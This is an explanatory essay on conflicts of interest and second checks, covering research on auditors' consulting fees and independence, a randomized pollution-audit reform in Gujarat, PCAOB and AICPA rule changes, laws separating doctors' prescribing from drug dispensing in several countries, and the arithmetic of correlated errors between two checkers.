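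Many companies cut back on non-audit services from their auditors before the SEC's rules under the new law took effect in 2003. In Bush's sample, the audit's share of fees rose from 40% to 50% in 2002 among companies that had never used Andersen. Among Andersen's former clients, it reached 65% with their new auditors. Bush reads this as managers trying to show that their new auditors were independent.

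### Do consulting fees buy leniency?

The SEC's disclosure rule gave researchers fee data for thousands of companies in 2001. Audit quality was difficult to measure because nobody has a list of the misstatements that auditors found but did not report. Researchers had to use indirect signs of manipulated profits.

The most common sign relies on accruals, the parts of profit for which no cash has yet moved, such as the estimated loss from customers who won't pay. Managers can change these estimates to improve the year's result. Researchers predict a normal level of accruals from the company's sales and assets, and treat the remainder, called discretionary accruals, as possible manipulation. This test is crude because a company that is growing fast or failing will have unusual accruals even without manipulation. Another sign is a profit that only just beats analysts' forecasts, which may mean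 that someone adjusted the figures to reach them.

The best evidence for the SEC's side was *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002), a study of just over 3,000 companies. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors had larger discretionary accruals and more often narrowly beat earnings forecasts, both signs of earnings management. Their share prices also dipped slightly when they disclosed the fees.

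The link between nonaudit services and accruals didn't hold up very well. In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) took a sample of similar size and adjusted expected accruals for each company's performance. The link then held only for accruals that reduced profit, whereas managers who pressure an auditor usually want profit to look higher. The study also showed no reliable effect on share prices.

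When a company may not survive another year, its auditor is supposed to say so in a "going concern" warning, which clients hate because it can frighten off lenders. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied more than 1,100 financially distressed companies and found that auditors with high non-audit fees were no less likely to issue the warning.

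*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) uses what is probably the most convincing measure, restatements, in which companies admit that their published accounts were wrong. It compares the fees paid from 1995 to 2000, before disclosure was compulsory, by companies that restated and similar ones that didn't. Fees for designing financial systems and for internal auditing, two of the services Congress banned, had no significant link with restatements. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor restated less often. Only fees for a residual group of unspecified services were associated with more restatements. Few companies were buying the services that most alarmed the SEC. Koh and colleagues cite the study's finding that only 5% of public companies bought any information-systems work from their auditor by the late 1990s.

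Koh and colleagues then tested the idea on disclosures from 1978 to 1980, when dependence should have been easier to detect because audit firms were cutting prices to win clients and audit partners controlled the consultants' budgets and pay. Yet companies that spent more on their auditor's other services had fewer small, suspicious earnings surprises, and investors treated their reported profits as more informative. Higher fees for information-systems work also went with smaller discretionary accruals. When the SEC withdrew the disclosure rule, share prices rose slightly and the quality of accounts didn't get worse.

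These results fit Andersen's claim that consulting gives an auditor useful knowledge. An accountant who installed a client's billing system knows where it might count a sale twice. In DeAngelo's formula, Andersen's claim was about the share of misstatements that auditors find, and the SEC's was about the share of those they report, so both could be right. If consulting raised the first share from 80% to 90%, the second could fall from 90% to 80% without leaving investors worse off, because auditors would still report 72% of all misstatements.

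None of these studies can settle the matter, because companies choose how much consulting to buy. Koh and colleagues concede that companies that care about good accounts may be the ones that buy systems work from their auditor. The bias can also run the other way. A company in the middle of a merger buys a lot of advice and has unusual accruals, however independent its auditor is. And a manager who fears looking too close to the auditor may buy nothing, which removes some of the cases where the fees would have mattered most.

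A more basic limitation is that every auditor in these samples was paid by the client being audited. Comparing them shows, at best, whether extra fees from consulting make an auditor more lenient. If the audit fee alone causes most of the bias, the studies would find little or no effect of consulting even though the auditors were biased. Testing this requires changing who pays the auditor.

### Changing who pays, in Gujarat

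*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studies pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory picks and pays the auditor, much as a company picks and pays its financial auditor.

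The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on 473 factories and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system. The new system assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly. Independent engineers remeasured a random 20% of the readings soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were close to the engineers'.

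Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors knew what result the factory wanted. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

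Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. So the improvement can't have come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones. Most of these firms evidently could measure pollution correctly and did so once they had a financial reason to.

The trial is much better evidence of cause than any of the fee studies, but it doesn't show which change produced the effect. It introduced random assignment, central payment and remeasurement together, and added only the accuracy bonus later. It is quite possible that remeasurement mattered most, since an auditor who expects an engineer to repeat his measurements has a reason to be honest regardless of who pays him.

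Remeasurement is much harder in financial audit. An engineer can return to a chimney within days and measure its emissions directly, but nobody can do that for the value of a loan that borrowers may or may not repay over twenty years. PCAOB inspectors review a sample of audits, but they mostly judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence and can rarely compare the accounts with a known truth. Financial auditors also face lawsuits and care about their reputations with investors, so they probably start from a better position than Gujarat's auditors did. I expect a similar reform to help in financial audit, but by less. A central fund would also create the problems of setting fees and matching auditors to companies whose businesses they understand.

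### Auditors who don't notice their own bias

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argue in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that most bad audits come from honest people who read ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them without realizing it. Accounting leaves plenty of room for this because auditors have to decide whether a loss is "material" or a debt "doubtful". Each small concession also makes the next one look normal.

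In one experiment, students playing auditors for either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company estimated its value. Their private estimates leaned towards their own client's interest, even though the researchers paid them for coming close to impartial experts' judgement. The bias was probably not deliberate, because students who were skewing their figures on purpose would have stopped when accuracy paid better. In another experiment, professional auditors read descriptions of doubtful accounting. They were about 30% more likely to accept it when they imagined that the company had hired them than when they imagined working for an outsider, even though no money was at stake and no real client could fire them.

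These experiments use brief, invented cases, whereas real audit firms have partners and review panels to correct a colleague's judgement. The accounting researcher Ronald King (2002) found in a laboratory game that belonging to a group with its own norms could cancel out the bias. Enron shows how that protection can fail, since Andersen had a review group and overruled it. Still, much of the bias in ordinary audits is probably the kind Bazerman and his colleagues describe, if only because few accountants would risk prison for an employer's fee.

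If Bazerman and his colleagues are right, threats of punishment will do less than Congress hoped. Sarbanes-Oxley introduced sentences of up to 20 years for destroying records to obstruct an investigation. That may stop people from shredding documents, but it can't deter an auditor who thinks his opinion is correct. Telling him to be objective won't help either, and disclosing his fees leaves him with the same conflict of interest (experiments suggest disclosure can make advice worse). Rules that remove the conflict work whether or not he is aware of it. Bazerman and his colleagues therefore wanted audit firms to do only audits, under fixed-term contracts. The client couldn't dismiss a firm during its contract or rehire it afterward.

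Unconscious bias also makes DeAngelo's two factors harder to separate. An auditor who persuades himself that a doubtful figure is acceptable doesn't believe he has found a misstatement. The client's money has then made him less likely to find an error as well as less likely to report one, and investigators may find no memo showing that he knew the figure was wrong.

### The reviewer that the PCAOB dropped

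In May 2024, the PCAOB adopted QC 1000, a new standard for how audit firms police their own work. It replaced standards that the profession had written for itself (SEC, *Order Granting Approval of QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control*, 2024). Each firm has to identify what could go wrong with its audits, take steps against it and evaluate its whole quality control system every year. The SEC approved the standard by three votes to two (Bramwell, *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*, 2024), and the PCAOB later delayed it by a year.

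The original version required firms that audit more than 100 public companies to appoint at least one outsider to review the firm's evaluation of its own quality control. Only 14 firms met that threshold in 2023. Audit firms and the US Chamber of Commerce objected, and some firms complained that they couldn't find qualified people. In 2026 the SEC replaced four of the PCAOB's five members, as Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes. In September the new board dropped the requirement for an outside reviewer.

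The board also relaxed other parts of the standard (PCAOB, 2026). A firm that finds a fault in one audit now has to look for similar faults in others only if the fault could have left the auditor without enough evidence or with the wrong conclusion. Firms must keep their quality control records for five years, down from seven. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), and QC 1000 takes effect on 15 December 2026.

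The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, gave the reviewer's conflict of interest as a reason for dropping the role. According to Ho's *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, Logothetis said the audit firm would choose, pay and evaluate the reviewer and could remove him, so the reviewer might preserve the relationship rather than challenge the firm. A real safeguard would need someone independent to control the reviewer's appointment and pay, which Logothetis thought would be hard to arrange for private firms.

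His diagnosis is convincing, but it applies equally to auditors. The company chooses them, pays them and can replace them, yet nobody concludes that audits are pointless. A reviewer with a motive to be lenient may still catch honest mistakes. Board member George Botic voted for the package but regretted this part of it. The board had considered keeping the reviewer for firms that audit more than 500 public companies, and he doubted that the cost would be a problem for the only five firms that do. Jeffrey Mahoney, writing for the PCAOB's investor advisers, argued that the board had underestimated the benefits by ignoring a recent change in who owns audit firms.

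### Outside investors in audit firms

Private equity funds buy companies with investors' money and aim to sell them at a profit, usually within several years. In *Financializing the Professions*, Abramova and Barrios (2025) linked more than 3,600 private equity deals between 1999 and 2024 to data on accounting firms. They found that private equity investment in accounting rose sharply after 2020, mostly among large firms below the top tier. By September 2026, funds held stakes in 46 firms that audit public-interest entities, according to the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). In November, Grant Thornton's advisory business, backed by the fund manager New Mountain Capital, completed its $5 billion purchase of CBIZ. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2026), the deal should make Grant Thornton the fifth-largest accounting firm in the United States.

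A fund can't buy an American audit firm outright, because licensed accountants must own the majority of it. Instead, the firm splits in two, an arrangement called an alternative practice structure. The accountants keep the audit practice, and everything else moves to a new company in which the fund buys a stake. The split resembles the separation that reformers have wanted since Kapnick, but the two halves usually keep working closely together, and the audit partners often own part of the new company, so they profit directly when it sells more consulting. The fund may also press for growth, have a say in what the partners earn, and own other companies that need an auditor.

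The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, proposed new ethics rules for these structures in December 2025. According to *AICPA Proposes Significant Changes to Ethics Rules Governing Private Equity Investments* (Knickrehm, Vargo and Jean-Baptiste, 2026), the rules would generally bar an audit firm from auditing the fund that controls its sister company, or other companies that the fund controls or strongly influences. Directors of the sister company who have authority over an individual audit partner's pay would have to follow the independence rules themselves. But the draft made an exception for investors who only invest and advise on budgets and strategy. It treated them as too passive to belong to the auditor's network, although a budget can put a lot of pressure on an audit.

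NASBA (2026), the national association of state regulators, criticized the draft, warning that close ties with private equity may threaten independence both in fact and in appearance. It reports that it and the state boards sent more than a third of the 81 comment letters, commonly complaining that the draft neglected the appearance of independence and was too complicated to enforce consistently. The AICPA's ethics committee rewrote the draft after a meeting in August 2026. The committee also discussed a separate rule to stop companies from investing in the firms that audit them (*PEEC to continue discussions on alternative practice structures*, Journal of Accountancy). By November the AICPA was asking for comments again (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Revised Ethics Guidance for Alternative Practice Structures*).

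## Separating prescribing from dispensing

A doctor who sells drugs has a reason to decide that her patients need them, just as an auditor who sells consulting to a client has a reason to overlook the client's errors. Patients find it hard to tell when a drug was unnecessary. Most sore throats get better without treatment, for example, but a patient who took an antibiotic will probably credit the drug. Many countries therefore bar doctors from dispensing drugs (supplying them to patients) and pharmacists from prescribing them.

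Of the four protections, removing a motive is the main one this rule provides. A pharmacist may also catch a mistake in the prescription, but she could do that while working in the doctor's own clinic. The evidence about the motive is better than in auditing, partly because Taiwan introduced the rule in some cities before others, and partly because researchers can send people posing as patients to see doctors.

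### How a doctor profits from a prescription

Suppose an insurer pays $10 for a month's supply of a generic blood-pressure drug and $50 for a brand-name drug that works equally well. A doctor who sells the drugs to her own patients buys the generic for $8 and the brand for $40. Her margin is 20% of the price in both cases, but she earns $2 on one and $10 on the other. If she has 200 patients on the drug, choosing the brand raises her profit from $400 to $2,000 a month and costs the insurer an extra $8,000. She can also earn more by adding a second drug, or by treating people who would do well without one. If a pharmacy with no ties to her sells the drugs, none of these choices affects her income.

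Real margins can be at least as large. Kaiser and Schmid (2013), in *Does Physician Dispensing Increase Drug Expenditures?*, give the example of a Swiss doctor who sells a drug with a factory price of 100 francs for 128 francs. The markup in francs rises with the factory price, so doctors earn more from selling more expensive drugs.

In Japan, the government sets the official price that insurance pays for a drug, but manufacturers choose what they charge doctors. A manufacturer that wants doctors to pick its drug can cut the wholesale price and let them keep the difference. Iizuka (2001), in *Experts' Agency Problems*, reports that hospitals kept a little over a fifth of the official price in 1995, and that the margin was worth about $43,000 per doctor in 1996. To try to reduce the margin, the government reset the official price every two years to the average wholesale price plus an allowance,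 which was 10% of the old official price by 1997. If the official price was 100 yen and doctors paid 78, the new official price would be 88, and the margin would fall from 22 yen to 10. But the manufacturer could then cut its wholesale price again.

### Where the rule applies

Around 1240, the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II issued medical laws for his kingdom of Sicily that barred doctors from partnering with apothecaries or running their own drug shops. Much of continental Europe later adopted similar rules. In East Asia, patients traditionally got their medicine from the doctor. Japan's government tried to separate the roles after the Second World War, but the doctors' association defeated the attempt, and doctors still dispensed 80% of drugs in 1995. Pharmacies now fill most outpatient prescriptions there, although doctors may still dispense.

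According to *Physician Dispensing and Drug Expenditures*, by Bodnar, Gravelle and colleagues, most OECD countries completely ban doctors from dispensing drugs, with exceptions including Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In England, doctors dispense mostly to rural patients who live more than a mile from a pharmacy. Most American states also allow doctors to dispense.

### Taiwan's exception for clinics with pharmacists

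Before March 1997, doctors in Taiwan dispensed drugs at nearly every clinic visit, and by unofficial estimates half of what insurance paid for drugs was profit. That month the government began separating prescribing from dispensing in Taipei and Kaohsiung, and it added Taichung and Chiayi a year later. Hsinchu and Tainan, two similar cities, had no such rule yet, so they can serve as controls. If drug spending fell in Taipei but not in Hsinchu, the rule is a more likely cause than a change that affected the whole island.

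After years of protests by doctors, the government made a large concession by letting clinics go on dispensing if they hired a pharmacist. The clinic paid the pharmacist's salary and kept the insurer's payments for the drugs. Almost no clinic had employed a pharmacist before, but about two thirds of clinics in Taipei and Kaohsiung soon did. Among those with at least 2,000 visits a month, the share was 95%.

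Insurance claims from the three months before and after the change show what happened to drug spending per visit, in US dollars.

| Clinics | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei and Kaohsiung, no pharmacist in the clinic | 3.21 | 2.88 | −0.33 |
| Taipei and Kaohsiung, pharmacist in the clinic | 3.34 | 3.33 | about 0 |
| Control cities | 3.19 | 3.24 | +0.05 |

In the first two cities, clinics without a pharmacist cut drug spending by 38 cents a visit, or 12%, compared with the control cities. In Taichung and Chiayi, they cut it by $1.21, or 36%. Doctors did this largely by ending more visits without a prescription. The share of such visits rose from 5% to 21% in the first two cities and from 4% to 33% in Taichung and Chiayi. Clinics that hired a pharmacist behaved almost exactly like those in the control cities.

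In those clinics, two people handled each prescription but the doctor still took the profit, so dividing the task didn't remove the doctor's financial motive. The comparison is imperfect because clinics chose whether to hire, and those that didn't were mostly small and may have differed in other ways. Among clinics with more than 800 visits a month, the effect was about half as large in Taipei and Kaohsiung but almost unchanged in Taichung and Chiayi.

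The insurer's total spending per visit didn't fall by a statistically significant amount in either pair of cities. To gain doctors' support, the government had raised their consultation fee by the equivalent of 80 US cents a visit, and it had doubled the dispensing fee so that pharmacies would take on the work. The 38 cents that clinics in Taipei and Kaohsiung saved on drugs covered less than half of the increase in the consultation fee. Doctors don't seem to have made up their losses by ordering more tests or seeing patients more often.

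Doctors didn't have to name the drugs in claims for cheap prescriptions, which were about 90% of the total, so nobody can tell whether they stopped giving useless drugs or useful ones. The effect may also have been fading. Over nine months, the saving in Taipei and Kaohsiung was 29 cents a visit rather than 38. Some doctors may have started taking payments to send patients to particular pharmacies, which the claims wouldn't show.

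### Korea's law of 2000

South Korea restricted doctors more tightly. From 1 July 2000, it banned them from dispensing to outpatients and banned pharmacists from prescribing, both of which had been allowed. Hospitals closed their outpatient dispensaries.

The South Korean government first discussed separating prescribing from dispensing in 1963. *Pharmaceutical Reform In South Korea And The Lessons It Provides* (Kim and Ruger, 2008) describes how it then missed starting dates in 1991 and 1999. When doctors threatened to close their clinics, the government raised outpatient consultation fees by 72% and prescribing fees fivefold for 2000. Doctors still held four general strikes after the law took effect, each lasting more than a week, and partial strikes continued in November.

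Antibiotics work against bacteria but not viruses, so a doctor who gives one for a viral infection is usually wasting it. Sylvia Park and her colleagues used this fact to test the law's effect. They compared prescribing before and after the law for 50,999 bouts of illness at 1,372 clinics, according to *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*, a summary from AHRQ, a US government health research agency.

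| Type of illness | Patients given an antibiotic before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 80.8% | 72.8% |
| Bacterial | 91.6% | 89.7% |

Doctors cut back most where the drug was useless, as one would hope if profit had driven some of the prescriptions. But almost three quarters of patients with viral illnesses still got an antibiotic from doctors who no longer sold it. Habit and patients' expectations probably explain many of these remaining prescriptions.

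Korea also had no control region, and another rule had changed shortly before the reform. Since 1999, insurance had reimbursed hospitals only what they had paid for a drug. This should already have removed their margin, although suppliers continued to give secret discounts. Kim and Ruger also doubt that antibiotic use fell for long, because production and imports kept rising after the reform.

The national insurer's drug spending doubled from 4.2 trillion won in 2001 to 8.4 trillion in 2006. Between 1999 and 2001, the average number of drugs per case fell from 6.09 to 5.80, but the cost of drugs per episode rose by 12%. Doctors were choosing more expensive products. At clinics, the share of high-price drugs in outpatient prescriptions rose from 26% to 34% in the year to March 2001.

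Kim and Ruger attribute part of this shift to foreign drug companies, which gave doctors sizable non-cash benefits. The law stopped doctors from profiting on drug sales, but manufacturers could still reward them for prescribing. Doctors who no longer bought their own stock also had less reason to look for cheap generics with wide margins, so the old system may have helped hold prices down even though it encouraged overuse.

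The law can't explain all of the later growth in drug spending. *Key components of increased drug expenditure in South Korea* (Kwon, Yang and Godman, 2015) divides the 43% rise between 2006 and 2010 into three parts. Prices of existing drugs fell by 14%, the quantity of drugs rose by 26%, and a shift towards more expensive drugs added 32% (0.86 × 1.26 × 1.32 ≈ 1.43). An ageing population with more chronic disease would have needed more drugs whoever dispensed them.

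Direct price cuts didn't hold Korea's drug spending down for long either. According to *The Effects of Cost Containment and Price Policies on Pharmaceutical Expenditure*, a large cut in April 2012 lowered drug spending per prescription by 13% to 17% for three common conditions, but spending then began to climb again. Drugs made up 22% of the country's health spending in 1999, 28.7% in 2006 and 24.6% in 2018. In 2018 Korea still had the third-highest antibiotic use in the OECD.

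### Evidence that isolates the motive

The reforms in Taiwan and Korea changed doctors' fees, patients' journeys and the role of pharmacists all at once, so they do not isolate the effect of profit on prescribing. Iizuka tested that effect more directly in Japan, where doctors earned different margins on different drugs. He compared more than 40 brands of blood-pressure drug, allowing for price and quality, to see whether doctors favoured the more profitable ones.

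Markups influenced what doctors prescribed, but doctors also considered what their patients paid. The 2001 draft of *Experts' agency problems* estimated that a doctor would let a non-elderly patient pay up to 79 cents more to earn an extra dollar, so the doctor gave slightly more weight to the patient's money than to his own. In a simulation that removed the markup but kept prices the same, use of the drugs studied fell by as much as 14% and spending by as much as 21%. The published version (Iizuka 2007) also finds that markups influence prescribing. *Physician Agency and Adoption of Generic Pharmaceuticals* (Iizuka 2012) found that doctors also respond to the difference in markup between a brand-name drug and its generic version.

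Experiments can also vary the doctor's motive from one visit to the next. For *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions* (Lu, 2014), Fangwen Lu and an assistant visited top-rated hospitals in Beijing in the summer of 2010, posing as relatives of a patient who lived far away. Doctors there drew salaries, but their performance pay often depended on what their hospital earned, and drug companies sometimes paid them kickbacks. The visitors told some doctors that they would buy the drugs at the hospital and others that the patient would buy them near home. They also told some doctors that the patient had government insurance and others that the patient did not. Lu assigned the four combinations at random across 196 visits.

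One of the two invented patients had slightly raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Medical guidelines advised against drugs at that level, so any doctor who prescribed one was overtreating him.

| Patient | Where he will buy | Monthly cost of drugs for diabetes and blood pressure | Doctors who prescribed the unneeded triglyceride drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | The doctor's hospital | 425 yuan | 64% |
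| Insured | Elsewhere | 325 yuan | 28% |
| Uninsured | The doctor's hospital | 299 yuan | 40% |
| Uninsured | Elsewhere | 307 yuan | 40% |

Costs jumped when the patient was insured and the doctor stood to profit, but neither condition had much effect alone. Doctors who stood to gain nothing wrote similar prescriptions for insured and uninsured patients, which counts against the more charitable explanation that doctors give insured patients better drugs because they can afford them. The profit motive also had little effect on total cost for uninsured patients. A doctor who sells to an uninsured patient risks losing the sale if the bill is too high, and doctors seem to have adjusted to this. They prescribed fewer brand-name drugs to uninsured patients who planned to buy at the hospital than to those who planned to buy elsewhere (68% against 80% of drugs), though the difference was only weakly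 significant.

Each figure for the triglyceride drug is based on only 25 visits, and one of the two visitors was Lu herself, who knew what she was testing. Both followed a memorised script, which limits how much they could have influenced the doctors. The result also fits Iizuka's data from Japan, where elderly patients paid a fixed fee per visit however much their drugs cost. He estimated that spending on their blood-pressure drugs would fall by 17% if they paid as younger patients did, which is close to the effect of removing the doctor's margin. The incentive to overprescribe seems to do the most harm when neither the doctor nor the patient pays for the drugs.

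Janet Currie, Wanchuan Lin and Juanjuan Meng found a larger effect in another Chinese experiment. Their simulated patients described symptoms of a viral sore throat, which doesn't call for antibiotics. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review of such studies, reports that doctors prescribed antibiotics in 85% of visits when they could profit and in 14% when the patient planned to buy elsewhere. That drop is much bigger than Korea's 8 percentage points. Doctors in the experiment knew that they would earn nothing from that patient's purchase, whereas Korea's law applied to doctors with long-established habits and patients who had come to expect a drug.

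### The Swiss dispute

Switzerland is a good place to study the long-term effect because its 26 cantons set their own rules. Between 2008 and 2010, thirteen let doctors dispense freely, four allowed it only where pharmacies were scarce, and nine banned it in law or in practice. Drug prices and the scope of compulsory insurance were the same in every canton. Kaiser and Schmid compared specialists in the German-speaking cantons, adjusting for the characteristics of doctors, patients and local markets. They left out the French- and Italian-speaking cantons, which all banned dispensing, because people there also use health care differently.

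They estimated that permission to dispense raised drug costs by about 30%, or 75 francs, per patient. Other medical costs rose by about 20%, perhaps because doctors who prescribe more also spend more time on consultations. A later paper, *Financial incentives and physician prescription behavior* (Burkhard, Schmid and Wüthrich, 2018), puts the increase in drug costs at 52% for general practitioners and 56% for specialists. The gap between the two studies suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on method. Burkhard and colleagues attribute most of the increase to doctors prescribing more drugs, not more expensive ones.

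Studies disagree about whether dispensing by doctors raises costs. *Selbstdispensation Studien als gesundheitspolitisches Instrument* (2016), an article in a Swiss medical journal, contrasts two University of Bern studies that found higher costs with one by the consultancy Polynomics that found lower drug costs. The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. Swiss pharmacies charge fixed fees that doctors don't, and Kaiser and Schmid excluded these fees to isolate the doctors' behaviour. That is the right choice for testing a motive, but insurers pay the fees too, so a ban would save less than 30% of drug costs.

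### Where the profit went

A government can also let hospitals keep their pharmacies but stop them from profiting on drug sales. China did this in stages by requiring hospitals to sell drugs at the price they had paid. *Physician-Induced Demand* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2021) compared hospitals with and without the policy. Drug expenses fell by 47%, but expenses for other services were 32% higher.

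Lu reports that drugs made up 40% to 50% of Chinese hospitals' revenue before the change. On a bill of 100 yuan with 45 yuan of drugs, the two effects would cut the drug charges to about 24 yuan and raise the other charges from 55 to about 73, for a total of 97 yuan. Some of the extra services may have been worth having, since the government had kept consultation fees very low, but a hospital that loses drug income and still needs the money has a reason to replace it.

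Korean hospitals responded similarly. The government regulated fees for insured services but not for uninsured ones, and the share of general hospitals' profits that came from uninsured services rose from 19% before the law to 26% afterwards. Doctors' clinics also gained from the reform. Their average annual income rose from 299 million won in 1998 to 338 million in 2001, while pharmacies' rose from 60 million to 305 million.

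In Japan, some doctors who stopped dispensing still profited from the drugs they prescribed. A pharmacy in front of the clinic often took over the dispensing, and Iizuka notes that the prescribing doctor often owned a share of it or received rebates. The government outlawed explicit ties of this kind in 1996, but they seem to have continued for some time. Taiwan's clinics with their own pharmacists have the same weakness, but it is harder to see in Japan because the clinic and the pharmacy are separate businesses on separate premises.

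Separation can therefore be worthwhile even if it saves no money. An unnecessary antibiotic can harm the patient and breeds resistant bacteria that harm other people, whereas an unnecessary blood test mostly wastes money. But a government that wants to cut total spending has to address doctors' whole income, including the fees that made drug sales important to them.

### The case for doctors who dispense

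Without a dispensing doctor, a patient in a remote village may have to travel far for medicine while ill, and some won't make the trip. Even in town, one visit is easier than two. After Korea's reform, consumers complained about the travel and time involved in getting treatment. Trottmann, Frueh and colleagues (2016), who worked for Polynomics and the insurer Helsana, note in *Physician drug dispensing in Switzerland* that combining the roles may also increase supply. Income from drugs can help keep a small country practice open.

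Many governments accept this and make exceptions. Korea exempts islands and rural areas without a medical institution, and places where the clinic and the pharmacy are more than a kilometre apart. Pharmacists in these areas may also supply drugs without a doctor's prescription. Yuk and Han compared purchases by 16,455 Korean pharmacies between 2011 and 2013, of which about 2% were in exempt areas. Painkillers and anti-inflammatory drugs made up a larger share of purchases in exempt areas, by about 3 percentage points after adjustment, and so did steroids, by 0.7 points, which is a big difference given that their average share elsewhere was only 0.27%. Antibiotics showed no clear difference.

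Looser control is one possible explanation, and the Korean government has reported many cases of harm from misused drugs in these areas. Another possible explanation is that farmers and old people have more aches, since the study adjusted for the age of the pharmacists but not of their customers. The study also tells us more about pharmacists who prescribe than about doctors who dispense.

An exception for places without a pharmacy still seems sensible, because the choice there is often between a doctor with a conflict of interest and no medicine. Paying rural doctors a fixed annual amount for running a dispensary, instead of a percentage of each drug's price, would remove their financial incentive to choose expensive drugs and to prescribe more items. A flat fee per item would remove only the first incentive, and in Switzerland volume was the larger problem.

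### Companies that own the clinic and the pharmacy

Frederick's law concerned doctors who owned a pharmacy, but in the United States a large company now often owns both the medical practice and the pharmacy. CVS Health runs clinics and doctors' practices alongside its pharmacy chain. Amazon opened an online pharmacy in 2020 and bought the medical group One Medical in 2023. In October 2025 it announced that it would put machines in One Medical offices in Los Angeles to dispense common drugs on the spot. The online company Hims & Hers connects customers with doctors for problems such as hair loss and obesity, and fills many of the prescriptions through affiliated pharmacies.

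A doctor on a fixed salary gains nothing from an extra prescription, even if her employer profits from it, so these arrangements may be safer than a doctor's own dispensary. But the doctors Lu visited in Beijing were also salaried, and performance pay let them share in the hospital's gains from prescribing. A company can also influence prescriptions without paying doctors for them. It decides how long a consultation lasts and which drug appears first on the doctor's screen. If it sells only a few treatments, most of its customers will arrive already wanting one of them.

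Manufacturers also have a financial interest in what doctors prescribe. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and Hims & Hers have each accused the other of letting sales interfere with medical decisions. Novo ended their partnership in June 2025 and accused Hims & Hers of selling mass-produced copies as though doctors had tailored them to each patient. Andrew Dudum, chief executive of Hims & Hers, replied that Novo had pressed his company to steer patients to Wegovy whether or not it was best for them.

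American federal law restricts doctors from referring patients to businesses in which they have a financial interest, but it mainly protects people with government insurance and does little for those who pay online themselves. Those patients do at least see the price, which seems to have restrained doctors in Beijing. An experiment like Lu's would work well for studying these companies. Simulated patients could tell half of the doctors that they planned to use another pharmacy, and researchers could compare what the two groups prescribed.

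## How many errors a second checker catches

A pharmacist who fills a prescription may also catch an honest mistake in it, such as a dose of 10 mg where the doctor meant 1 mg.

If two people each miss one error in ten, together they will usually miss more than one in a hundred, because the errors that get past the first person are usually harder than average for the second to catch.

### The chance that both miss an error

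If a checker scores 1 for every error she misses and 0 for every error she catches, her average score is her miss rate, p, and the standard deviation of her scores is √(p(1 − p)). The product of her score and her colleague's on the same error is 1 only when both miss it, so the average of these products is the chance that both miss.

The correlation between their scores, r, is by definition that average minus p₁p₂, divided by the two standard deviations multiplied together. Rearranging gives:

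chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If each checker misses 10% of errors, the share that both miss is 1% plus r times 9%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 errors, of which the first checker misses 100.

| Correlation | Both miss | Errors the second checker catches out of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

The second checker catches 90% of all errors in every row, so her employer can't judge how useful she is from her own results. A much weaker checker who missed 55% of errors, independently of the first checker, would be as useful as the one in the middle row. An employer choosing a second checker should therefore consider how much her mistakes overlap with the first checker's, as well as how many she makes.

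### Why people miss the same errors

Two checkers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose that of every 100 errors, 90 are easy to catch and 10 are hard, and each checker misses 3 of the easy ones and 7 of the hard ones. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if chance alone decides which of the easy and hard errors each one misses, both will miss about 0.1 of the easy errors and 4.9 of the hard ones on average. That is 5% of the total, five times the 1% you get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

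Checkers with the same training are more likely to miss the same errors, because they tend to find the same things hard. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation of giving opioids to hospital patients, nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates and choosing the right syringe, while physicians more often noticed a documented allergy. A nurse and a physician may therefore catch more errors together than two nurses would, although the simulation didn't test that.

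The second checker may also see the first one's answer. If a nurse holds up a syringe and asks, "That's 5 ml, isn't it?", her colleague will probably confirm the volume without working out whether it is the right dose. Researchers call this a primed check. Trust can have a similar effect. A pharmacist who respects a consultant may assume there is a good reason for an odd dose.

Hospitals can deal with priming by hiding the first answer until the second person has written down her own. This doesn't help with errors that come from shared training, which require a checker with a different background or method.

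### What pharmacists catch

Pharmacists found errors in 10.5% of 33,012 new medication orders during routine work on 38 randomly chosen days at a teaching hospital in north-west England (Tully and Buchan, 2009). Nobody searched for the errors they overlooked, so the share they missed can't be calculated from this study.

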